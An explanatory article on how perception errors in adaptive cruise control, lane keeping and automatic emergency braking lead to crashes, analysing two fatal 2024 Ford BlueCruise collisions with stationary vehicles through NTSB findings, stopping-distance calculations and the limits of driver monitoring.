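# How perception errors become hazards in adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic emergency braking

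## How driver assistance turns sensor data into braking and steering

Advanced driver assistance systems use sensor data to warn the driver, brake or steer. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has set and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts towards a lane line, while lane centring continuously holds it in the middle of the lane. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, often after a forward collision warning (FCW) has alerted the driver. All of these functions act on a computed picture of the road, which shows what objects are there, how they are moving and where the car itself is heading. Software rebuilds this picture many times a second.

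At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 72 mph with ACC and lane centring engaged hit a Hyundai Elantra that was stationary in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Two people died. The Ford's recorders showed no braking or evasive steering. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered a log of what the software had computed about its surroundings in the last two seconds. According to the log in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the software's target 2.0 seconds before impact was a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well off to the right. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it had no target. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, while AEB required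 a confidence of 5.

The investigators found no mechanical defect in the Ford, and nothing blocked its camera. A car in that condition can still drive into a stopped one without braking, because each step between sensor and brake can lose an object or distort the data about it.

### From echo and image to objects

A radar sends out radio waves. The echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and its frequency shift gives the closing speed directly, by day or night. Telling objects apart is harder. A stopped car reflects radio waves as well as a moving one does, so *Modeling and simulation of adaptive cruise control system* (2020) overstates the problem when it calls radar unable to detect static objects. But signs, overpasses and bridge abutments also reflect radio waves, which makes a stopped car hard to pick out among them. Manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold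 AEB for a stationary object that only the radar has detected, as the NTSB explains.

A camera captures outlines, brake lights and lane lines but does not measure distance. Software has to estimate distance from the image, and *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) rates these estimates as limited in accuracy and best suited to short ranges. Cameras also perform poorly in low light and in scenes that mix glare with deep shadow. Manufacturers differ on whether a camera is enough. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) lists Tesla Autopilot and Subaru EyeSight as camera-only systems, while the open-source driving software Apollo and OpenPilot combines camera and radar. The Mach-E had a camera at the top of the windshield and five radars, including a forward-facing mid-range unit.

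Detection turns the raw data into a list of objects, and classification gives each object a label. For camera images, a neural network trained on labelled pictures usually does both at once. It draws a box around part of the image and attaches a class and a score, such as 93 percent pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid warn that this score is usually not a statistically robust measure of uncertainty, and that such networks tend to be over-confident on inputs that were rare in training. A separate network often detects lane lines. For instance, the small lane-keeping and ACC pipeline in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses YOLO v8n for the vehicle ahead and LaneNet for the lines.

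Tracking then links the measurements of one object over time into a running record, called a track, usually with a Kalman filter. For each new measurement, the filter predicts where the object should be from its last position and speed, then takes a value between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever has the smaller expected error. This smooths out noise and gives a speed even from sensors that measure only position, but it adds delay. An object that has just come into view has no history, so its first speed estimates are poor, and designers commonly require several consistent measurements before the car acts on a track.

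Sensor fusion combines radar and camera data about an object. Agreement between the two raises confidence, which the Ford's log records as a score from 0 to 5. Ford's forward collision warning could go off on radar data alone if the object was moving, but for automatic emergency braking, Ford required high confidence from radar and camera combined.

### Which object is in the way

Most objects around a car, such as parked cars, oncoming traffic and trucks in the next lane, are not in its path. To find the one that is, the software has to predict the car's path for the next few seconds. It can estimate the path from the car's motion, since speed divided by yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) gives the radius of the curve the car is on. It can also use lane lines detected by the camera. A small error in the estimated curve becomes a large sideways error in the predicted path far ahead.

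Altendorfer and Wirkert (2017), in *Path Assignment Techniques For Vehicle Tracking*, show how the choice works. They divide the road ahead into five strips: the car's own path, one strip on each side of it, and whatever lies beyond those. Call the estimated sideways position of a vehicle y, the left and right edges of a strip l and r, and the combined uncertainty of all these positions σ. The probability that the vehicle is in that strip is then

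P = Φ((r − y)/σ) − Φ((l − y)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a bell-curve error stays below a given value. Take a vehicle exactly in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. With σ at 0.3 metres, the formula makes it practically certain that the vehicle is in the lane. With σ at 2 metres the probability drops to about 62 percent, though the vehicle has not moved. The software assigns a strip only if the probability passes a threshold; otherwise the vehicle belongs to no path and cannot become a target.

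An estimate from yaw rate alone also jitters, so a target can flicker in and out of the path. Heavy smoothing stops the flicker but slows the response when the car or the vehicle ahead changes lanes. Altendorfer and Wirkert use the raw measurements to place each vehicle relative to the path, and smooth only after that. They tested two filters on about 117 minutes of recorded highway and country-road driving. With both, more correct assignments came with more false ones, though one filter had a better trade-off.

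This step also differs between ACC and AEB, because ACC has to identify the vehicle the car is following and AEB the object the car is most likely to hit. These are usually the same. In a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead changes lane and uncovers a stopped one, the software has to drop the first vehicle as its target and start tracking the stopped one with almost no earlier data on it.

Once the system has selected a target, threat assessment computes how urgent the situation is, mostly from distance and closing speed, and a controller turns the result into throttle, brake or steering. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* controls speed with a PID controller, which reacts to the present error in speed, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The paper pairs this controller with three different steering laws. All three combinations take the same observations, so a misplaced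 lane line affects the steering whichever law is used.

Molloy and McDermid point out that the decision stage has to treat the computed picture as true, because it has no other source to check it against. Correct decision software can therefore produce dangerous behaviour. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for the condition in which the picture differs significantly from the real road. The difference has to be significant because every such picture lags the world a little and is coarse at long range.

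### How much each function may do, and who is responsible

ACC has the least authority over the brakes. It slows the car at a rate passengers find comfortable and leaves emergencies to the driver or other systems. Under ISO 15622, the ACC standard (ISO, 2018), a full-speed-range system will try to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, within its limited deceleration, but ACC "is not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects". Above 65 mph, Ford's version did not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford's reason was that the system might otherwise brake for signs and overpasses.

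AEB may brake almost as hard as the tyres allow, which is about 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on a dry road. It brakes this hard only briefly and only on strong evidence, because unnecessary hard braking endangers the traffic behind. A needless warning does much less harm, so designers let forward collision warning (FCW) trigger on weaker evidence.

Steering assistance works with small corrections. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s international approval rules for cars that steer and control speed together, the manufacturer specifies the lateral acceleration up to which the system keeps the car in its lane. For passenger cars, that figure may not exceed 3 m/s², which at 71 mph corresponds to a curve with a radius of about 340 metres. Even a small mistaken correction can take a car out of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane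 has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and a mistaken sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² moves it that far in 1.3 seconds.

ACC and lane centring running together make up a Level 2 system on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. At Level 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. In its chart of the levels, SAE (2022) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". AEB does not count towards a level. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes momentary interventions from driving automation because they leave the driver's role unchanged.

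UNECE also holds the driver responsible throughout, so when a Level 2 system misses a vehicle, the driver is supposed to catch the mistake. But it acknowledges that the better the system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Its regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver, give warnings, and finally stop if the driver does not respond. The car must also have AEB, which the Level 2 system may not suppress. In the United States, Mach-E drivers could switch AEB off and keep using the Level 2 system, though AEB was on in the Philadelphia crash. NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of that crash. She was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone.

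### How the picture goes wrong

Errors in the computed picture fall into six types. In a missed detection, the system does not report a real object. In a false detection, it reports an object that isn't there or reports a harmless one as an obstacle. It can also give a real object the wrong distance or speed, the wrong class, or the wrong lateral position. Even when it gets every object right, it can predict the car's path incorrectly.

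The classes of error overlap, since a large position error amounts to a miss in one place plus a false object in another, as Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*. They also give rough sizes at which errors become dangerous. For position, the size is about 1 metre, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. For speed, it is about 3 m/s, the typical difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. They add that no threshold holds in every situation.

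Molloy and McDermid sort the vehicle's resulting behaviour into omission (not braking when needed), commission (braking when nothing is there) and incorrect action (steering too little for the bend). The table lists the six error classes against the three functions.

| Error | Adaptive cruise control | Automatic emergency braking | Lane keeping and centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No slowing behind a slower vehicle, or acceleration towards it | No braking, or braking too late | Missed lane line: loss of steering support, drift out of the lane |
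| False detection | Needless slowing | Hard braking with no hazard, risk of a rear-end collision | False line, such as an old marking: steering towards it |
| Wrong distance or speed | Gap too short or slowing too late; needless slowing if the object seems too near | Late or weak braking; braking without need if the object seems too near | Little direct effect from other vehicles |
| Wrong class | No response to a vehicle that the software labels as roadside structure | Braking withheld, or a wrong forecast of where a person will move | Road edge or barrier in the role of a lane line: steering towards it |
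| Wrong lateral position | Vehicle in the lane ignored, or one in the next lane followed | No braking for an object in the path, or braking for one beside it | Course off centre, possibly over the line |
| Wrong path | Wrong vehicle followed in a bend | Braking for a roadside object, or none for the vehicle ahead | Steering out of the lane |

Buerkle and colleagues treat false detections as a comfort problem, not a safety-critical one. Molloy and McDermid disagree, and for AEB they have the better case, because a car that brakes hard on an open road for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. None of the errors requires a broken part, so engineers treat them under a separate standard, ISO 21448 (Safety of the intended functionality, SOTIF), while ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults.

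### Time to collision and the last moment to brake

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left before impact if neither changes speed. In the Philadelphia log, the moving vehicle 71 metres ahead had a TTC of 7.3 seconds, because it was travelling at 48 or 49 mph and the Ford was closing on it at only about 22 mph. The stopped Elantra was a few metres nearer, and its true TTC was 2.0 seconds. A system with the moving vehicle as its target would have calculated that it had plenty of time.

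Whether 2.0 seconds is enough depends on the brakes. A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a takes a time v/a to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so its average speed on the way is v/2, and the stopping distance is

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a.

Braking must begin at that distance at the latest. At speed v, the car would cover the distance in (v²/2a)/v = v/2a, which is the TTC at the last moment when braking alone can still prevent the collision. With a at 8 m/s², a hard but realistic stop on a dry road, the numbers are:

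| Speed | Stopping distance v²/2a | Latest TTC for braking v/2a |
|---|---|---|
| 71 mph (31.7 m/s) | about 63 m | 2.0 s |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | about 25 m | 1.3 s |

The higher speed is 1.6 times the lower one, and the stopping distance is 2.5 times as long. NTSB calculated that the Ford was about 64 metres from the Elantra two seconds before impact. The Ford's log begins at that point, almost exactly the last moment when the car could have stopped in time. The stationary vehicle first appears in the log 1.6 seconds later, with 15 metres left. Braking immediately at 8 m/s² would then have cut the impact speed from 72 to about 63 mph.

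Real brakes also need time to build up force. Assuming this takes 0.2 seconds and the car decelerates at 1 g, the NTSB puts the latest braking point for a car travelling at 62 mph at 146 feet (44.5 metres) from the obstacle. A car travelling at 74 mph that starts to brake at the same point still hits the obstacle at about 39 mph.

If the object ahead is moving, the closing speed Δv replaces v in both formulas, so an error in the object's estimated speed affects both results. Suppose a car travelling at 71 mph is 63 metres from a stopped vehicle, and its tracker wrongly estimates that the vehicle is moving forward at 3 m/s. The computed TTC rises from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds, and the computed braking requirement falls from 8 to about 6.6 m/s². A system that brakes only as hard as its estimate requires will brake too gently until the estimate improves.

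### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Standard accuracy scores for detectors do not capture any of this. In them, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, complain, a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs as much as a missed vehicle 10 metres straight ahead. Their alternative is to ask how much braking each error would demand. For a distance R, a closing speed Δv and a reaction delay t, which they set at 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration in the simplest case is

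a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

For a missed object, they take the highest value during the miss, reasoning that one bad instant is enough. For a false object, they add up the speed the car would lose for as long as the false detection lasts.

One study tested three research detectors, all based on lidar (a laser scanner) and one also using a camera, on two public collections of recorded driving. In one case, a detector missed a vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, but the braking demand never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both cars were slowing to a stop. In another, a detector missed a vehicle in its own lane for 19 seconds, and the demand reached the top of the scale, 10 m/s². The misses lasted about equally long, but the braking demand differed because of distance and closing speed.

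The scores for false objects are more debatable. A phantom that caused mild braking of 1.5 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s of lost speed, nearly twice as much as one that caused braking of 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. The score is a reasonable measure of disruption to the trip but a doubtful measure of danger, since a driver following behind can cope with the mild braking far more easily.

On one of the two collections, 70 to 84 percent of the misses and 76 to 93 percent of the false objects fell into the range Kaul and colleagues call safe. The remainder probably overstates the danger, because their filter does not account for lanes and about 90 percent of the missed cars they rated critical lay outside the car's path. Because the recordings cannot react, the method can only identify errors that might matter, not show which of them would have ended in a crash.

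How long a missed detection lasts also matters, because it affects the tracker. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds in highway traffic was enough to delay emergency braking and cause collisions, because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Speed matters because braking distance, v²/2a, grows with the square of speed, and where cars reach high speeds probably matters too. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure at high speed did more harm in free driving than at intersections.

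The supervising driver has less time than the formulas suggest. In a simulator experiment cited by NTSB, Horrey and Wickens measured how quickly drivers responded to a hazard that appeared just after they had looked back at the road. Drivers took 1.5 seconds on average after short glances into the car and 2 seconds after long ones, and they collided more often after the long ones. At 71 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond has to start 3.5 seconds before impact, about 110 metres from the obstacle, to brake in time. AEB can wait until 2 seconds before impact, so a driver who waits to see whether it will act can no longer stop in time. The only earlier sign is that ACC has not begun to slow the car, because comfortable braking for a stopped vehicle, at 2 m/s², would have to begin about 250 metres away, nearly 8 seconds before impact.

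## Adaptive cruise control and stopped vehicles: the two Ford BlueCruise crashes

Eight days before the Philadelphia crash, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, another 2022 Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, which combines ACC and lane centring. It allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped for the purpose, as long as a camera on the steering column detects that they are looking ahead. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

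A module in the Philadelphia car stored what its software had computed about the road in the last two seconds before the crash, but the same module in the San Antonio car stored nothing about its crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. The NTSB pointed out that the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards, and it never found out why the data was missing. The Philadelphia crash is therefore the better source on the software. The San Antonio crash is more useful for judging what an attentive driver could have done, because the road was straight and well lit and there is a record of the driver's glances.

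### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia module saved a set of values every 0.2 seconds. The first three columns below give the main entries from the log the NTSB published. The last two, calculated from the Ford's recorded speeds, show how far the Ford was from the Elantra and how fast it would have hit the Elantra if full braking at 8 m/s² had begun at that moment.

| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed | Target in the log | Distance left | Impact speed with full braking from here |
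|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 mph | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right, confidence 0 | 64 m | 0 (stops just short) |
| 1.8 | 71.0 mph | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right, confidence 0 | 57 m | 21 mph |
| 1.6 | 70.9 mph | No vehicle | 51 m | 31 mph |
| 1.4 | 70.8 mph | No vehicle | 45 m | 38 mph |
| 1.0 | 70.9 mph | No vehicle | 32 m | 50 mph |
| 0.6 | 71.5 mph | No vehicle | 19 m | 60 mph |
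| 0.4 | 71.7 mph | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left, confidence 0 | 13 m | 64 mph |
| 0.2 | 72.0 mph | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left, confidence 0 | 6 m | 68 mph |
| 0 | 72.3 mph | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0; collision warning requested | 0 m | 72 mph |

The target in the first two lines was probably a Hyundai Genesis. It had been ahead of the Ford in the left lane, but its driver swerved around the Elantra and the broken-down Toyota Prius in front of it, then lost control. The Genesis's recorded position was in the centre lane, about 7 metres beyond the Elantra. The software was still reporting a car that had left the lane, although the stopped Elantra was in the lane and nearer.

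The blank that follows is harder to interpret. According to the NTSB, "no vehicle" means no detection within 150 metres. But the agency also notes that the module stores data only on the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane, although the software tracks many objects at once. Perhaps neither sensor had detected the Elantra, or perhaps the radar had an echo from it that the software had not classified as a vehicle in the Ford's lane. The confidence score does not show which happened, because it was also 0 for the Genesis, which the software was evidently tracking.

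The camera reported no threat at any point before impact. It also saved one still per second. The still from two seconds before impact shows only lights or reflectors in the distance. The next, from one second before impact, is only 120 by 160 pixels, but it shows a recognisable car about 100 feet away and what appears to be a person beside it. The Elantra was therefore in the camera's view for at least a second, but the object-detection step did not identify it as a threat. The NTSB infers that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar alone, which would explain why AEB did not act on it.

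In the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, the software requested a forward collision warning. The module does not record whether the chime sounded, and by then the Ford was at most 6 metres from impact. Its speed had risen from 70.7 to 72.3 mph with no foot on the accelerator. The NTSB treats the speed as steady, and a slight crest in the road might explain the small increase. ACC also accelerates when it has no target and the car is below its set speed.

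### What braking could still have achieved

The last column of the table comes from the stopping-distance formula. Braking at a constant deceleration a over a distance d takes 2ad off the square of the speed. A car that starts at speed v with only d metres left therefore hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2ad).

At 1.6 seconds before impact, the Ford was travelling at 31.7 m/s with 51 metres left. Braking at 8 m/s² from that point would have reduced its impact speed to √(31.7² − 2 × 8 × 51), about 14 m/s or 31 mph. Braking early reduces impact speed far more than braking late, because braking subtracts from the square of the speed. Starting 1.6 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed by 40 mph, while starting 0.6 seconds before would have cut it by less than 12 mph.

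These figures slightly overstate the car's braking ability because they assume the brakes reach full force immediately. Under the NTSB's assumptions of a short build-up and a harder stop at 1 g, a car at 71 mph needs about 58 metres to stop, so the Ford had to start braking at least 1.8 seconds before impact. By either calculation, the last moment to brake in time fell within the first two lines of the log, when the software's target was the Genesis. Detecting the Elantra during the blank second could not have prevented the collision, but it could have greatly reduced the impact speed.

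Reducing impact speed can save lives. The NTSB cites a study by Doecke and colleagues (2020) that put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. In Philadelphia, braking from 1.4 seconds before impact would have slowed the Ford to about 38 mph. But the Prius's driver was standing next to the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out of it. The study's estimates are for people sitting in cars, so they are a poor guide to the risk these two faced, and 38 mph could still have killed both. The estimates apply better to San Antonio, where the Honda's driver was seated and belted.

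### Why ACC does not brake for vehicles that have never moved

Ford's ACC is designed not to slow at high speed for vehicles it has never registered as moving, so neither car's ACC would have slowed it even if the sensors had detected the stopped vehicle perfectly. The NTSB gives the cut-off as above 65 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Neither agency explains the difference, but it does not matter here because both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph.

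If ACC is following a car that slows to a stop, it keeps that car as a target, but it does not target a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it, such as a broken-down vehicle or the last one in a queue.

Speed measured by radar does not distinguish a stopped car from the signs and bridges around it, because they all approach at the same speed. If the radar has detected an object moving along the road, that object cannot be a sign or a bridge.

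The problem is worse for ACC than for AEB because ACC has to detect a stopped car from farther away. To slow gently from 71 mph, it has to pick out the car at about 250 metres, where an 11-foot lane, the width at the Philadelphia site, fills less than one degree of the sensor's view. The software also has to estimate the lane's path. In a bend of radius R, the lane shifts sideways by about d²/2R over a distance d. Before the roadworks, the bend on Interstate 95 at the crash site had a radius of 5,729 feet (1,746 metres), which gives a shift of 18 metres at 250 metres. If the software's estimate of the curvature is off by 10 percent, its predicted path at that distance is off by 1.8 metres, more than half the lane's width. At 64 metres, the same error moves the path by only 12 centimetres. A roadside post that is correctly placed outside the path at short range can therefore appear to be inside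 it at long range.

Ford gave the NTSB the same reasons in general terms. It said that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at the long ranges involved in high-speed driving, and that sudden, unnecessary braking endangers surrounding traffic. It called its balance between the two risks consistent with the rest of the industry, which is plausible given the ISO standard's exemption for stationary objects.

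The argument supports caution at long range better than it supports Ford's rule. The cut-off depends on the vehicle's speed, not its distance from the object, so it still applies when a stopped car is 60 metres ahead and the lane assignment has become reliable. Ford leaves that range to AEB. At highway speed, the vehicle therefore doesn't brake gently for a stopped car, and it brakes hard only if AEB reaches its highest level of confidence in the last two seconds or so.

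The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention that ACC will not slow for stationary vehicles above the cut-off speed. It also gives the car's top speed as the upper limit at which AEB can detect moving or stationary vehicles, and warns of reduced performance at night. The NTSB calls this information somewhat conflicting.

### What the sensors missed

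Ford's AEB was switched on in both cars but never requested braking, although it had no rule against responding to stationary vehicles. In Philadelphia, the direct reason was that the software did not reach the required confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current AEB systems, which combine radar and camera, to reach it at high speed in darkness, with a stationary vehicle ahead and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The NTSB also concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the Fords' AEB and FCW.

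The distinction between vehicles excluded by design and vehicles missed is less clear for AEB than for ACC, because the confidence threshold is also a design choice. With a lower threshold, the radar detection 0.4 seconds before impact might have led to braking, but braking that late would have achieved little, and a lower threshold causes more false braking. The more important failure was that the software did not report a stationary vehicle until the car was 13 metres away.

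Several features of the Philadelphia scene may have contributed. The Elantra stood between two street lamps, 170 feet past one and 114 feet short of the other, with little direct light. Its central brake light was off. Its other rear lights were either on or reflecting the Ford's headlights, though a driver in the next lane remembered seeing hazard lights. The car stood at a slight angle, left of the lane's centre. A steel barrier with vertical blades on top ran along the far side of a 4.5-foot shoulder, so the radar had other stationary metal close to the car. The NTSB does not say whether the barrier played a role.

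Poor lighting at the Philadelphia site is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AEB also did nothing in the San Antonio crash, where the road was straight and lamps lit all the lanes. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on there too, as the NTSB concluded from the stretched filament of one bulb and police video of a flashing hazard light. Both crashes happened at night and at highway speed, and both involved a stationary vehicle. The comparison is limited because the San Antonio module did not store its data, so nobody knows whether that car's software detected the Honda at all.

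### Whether another car had hidden the stopped one

Whether these crashes were cut-outs matters for judging both the sensors and the driver, because neither can respond to a car that is hidden from view.

In the San Antonio crash, the Ford had room to stop after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. That vehicle, a Chevrolet Cruze in the centre lane, moved quickly to the right to avoid the stopped Honda. Its driver then saw the crash in her mirror, between 5 and 15 seconds later by her varying estimates. At 74.7 mph the Ford would cover 167 metres in 5 seconds, more than twice the 70 metres it needed to stop at 8 m/s². The Ford's driver did not report seeing another vehicle in front of him, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind the Cruze. The road gave a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds away. From that distance even ACC would have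 had room to stop the car gently, since braking at 2 m/s² would have taken about 280 metres.

The Philadelphia crash may have been a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes a stopped vehicle. The NTSB left the question open because the log covers only two seconds. When the log begins, the Genesis is already just past the Elantra, so it must have left the lane earlier, and the Elantra must have been exposed for at least 2 seconds before impact. The bend and the crest allowed a view of at least 524 feet (160 metres), which is about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Genesis therefore probably exposed the Elantra between 2 and 5 seconds before impact.

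At the 5-second end of that range, the software would have had about 3 seconds to detect the Elantra, confirm it and start braking in time to stop. At the 2-second end, it would have had to brake at once for an object it had no earlier measurements of, and a tracker that waits for several consistent measurements will not do that. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, also uses 2 and 3 seconds in its cut-out tests, but the revealed car is still moving and the test car travels at no more than 56 mph.

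The Ford's speed removed much of the margin for stopping. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, the same view would have lasted 7.9 seconds, and the Ford would have needed about 25 metres to stop. The Ford would also have been below ACC's cut-off speed, so ACC could have slowed for the Elantra if the sensors had detected it. The NTSB judged that at 45 mph AEB and FCW would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

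### The drivers, and the system that watched them

When ACC, AEB and the warning all fail, the driver is the remaining safeguard, and BlueCruise uses its camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The software raises an alert after the driver has looked away for 5 continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the windshield resets the timer.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (The NTSB elsewhere gives his total time looking at the road as 0.4 seconds, but its itemised list adds up to one second.) Each glance at the screen was well short of the 5-second limit, so the software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. He told police,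 "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Under the same rule, a driver who looked up for 0.2 seconds in every 5 could keep his eyes off the road 96 percent of the time and never get an alert. Such short glances are of little use for noticing a stopped car. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. The participants missed 57 percent of the hazards, though these were sudden and obvious.

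Longer looks away had already set off alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the San Antonio driver's crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A system that met Euro NCAP's driver monitoring requirements would have caught this pattern. It would have to warn drivers after they look away for 3 seconds at once or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

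In Philadelphia the software failed differently, registering the driver's gaze as on the windshield for all of the last five seconds and rating her attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, around a dark, rectangular object that looked like a phone. To test the software, NTSB investigators put a stand-in driver in another Mach-E, matched his posture to the picture and had him look at a phone held in that place. The software classified his gaze as on the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

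The stand-in was three inches taller than the driver, so the match was not exact. The test shows only that she could have looked at a phone without triggering an alert. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and the NTSB could not examine the phone for other uses, so it calls phone use likely rather than certain. Her drinking is better documented. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal limit of 0.08, based on a hospital blood sample taken three and a half hours later. She also had traces of cannabis in her blood, but investigators could not determine their effect. The monitoring software has no function for detecting alcohol or cannabis.

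Both cars thus had a second perception error, about the driver. In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's gaze correctly, but the rule for judging it was too lenient. In Philadelphia, the camera got the direction of the driver's gaze right, but apparently not what the driver was looking at.

An attentive driver could have avoided the San Antonio crash, as the driver of the Cruze showed. This is less certain for the Philadelphia crash, because the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would have had time relies partly on the 45 mph limit. At 71 mph, a driver needs about 3.5 seconds to respond and stop, and the Genesis may not have left that much time. An attentive driver could still have steered, but the Genesis's driver steered around the Elantra and ended up against the barriers.

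There are also reasons to doubt that supervision works as a general safeguard. The NTSB cites decades of research in which people were poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. It also cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, of owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. Between 12 and 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The IIHS also compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to those of similar models with only crash avoidance features, and found no reduction from Level 2. Those cars date from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed.

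### Probable causes and Ford's position

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from relying too much on the automation. The agency found that the inability of the Ford's system, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit and may have stopped for that reason.

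The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was a combination of alcohol, likely phone use and overreliance on the automation. The driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

Only the San Antonio finding mentions the inability to detect the stopped car, which is odd because Philadelphia is the crash with a log that shows it. The NTSB may have left it out of the Philadelphia finding because of how much it blamed speed there, but the sequence of failures inside the car was at least as clear in Philadelphia as in San Antonio.

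The criticism of speed control concerns Intelligent ACC, an optional mode that adjusts the set speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise does not require it, and drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that Intelligent ACC was off in Philadelphia because the Ford was going faster than the mode would have allowed. Even at its highest setting, it would have let the Ford approach the Elantra at 65 mph, which equals the NTSB's figure for the stationary-vehicle cut-off and exceeds NHTSA's.

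Based on these findings, the NTSB recommends that Ford let BlueCruise work only with AEB switched on, and with speed tolerances that suit the road and the system's abilities. It also recommends driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and keeps the time that drivers look away as short as possible. It does not ask Ford to change the ACC cut-off or the confidence that AEB requires. For braking, it points to a new federal AEB standard, which will apply to most new cars from September 2029. Cars already on the road would therefore keep their present limits unless Ford changed them voluntarily or through a recall.

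Ford has maintained that the conditions were beyond the whole industry's sensing technology, and that suppressing stationary objects at high speed was a reasonable way to avoid false braking. After the NTSB published its findings, Ford pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking and promised to consider the recommendations seriously, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said when announcing the findings that manufacturers and regulators must ensure that such technology keeps all road users safe (NTSB, 2026).

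### NHTSA's engineering analysis

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA25001) on January 17, 2025. This step must come before a recall decision, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

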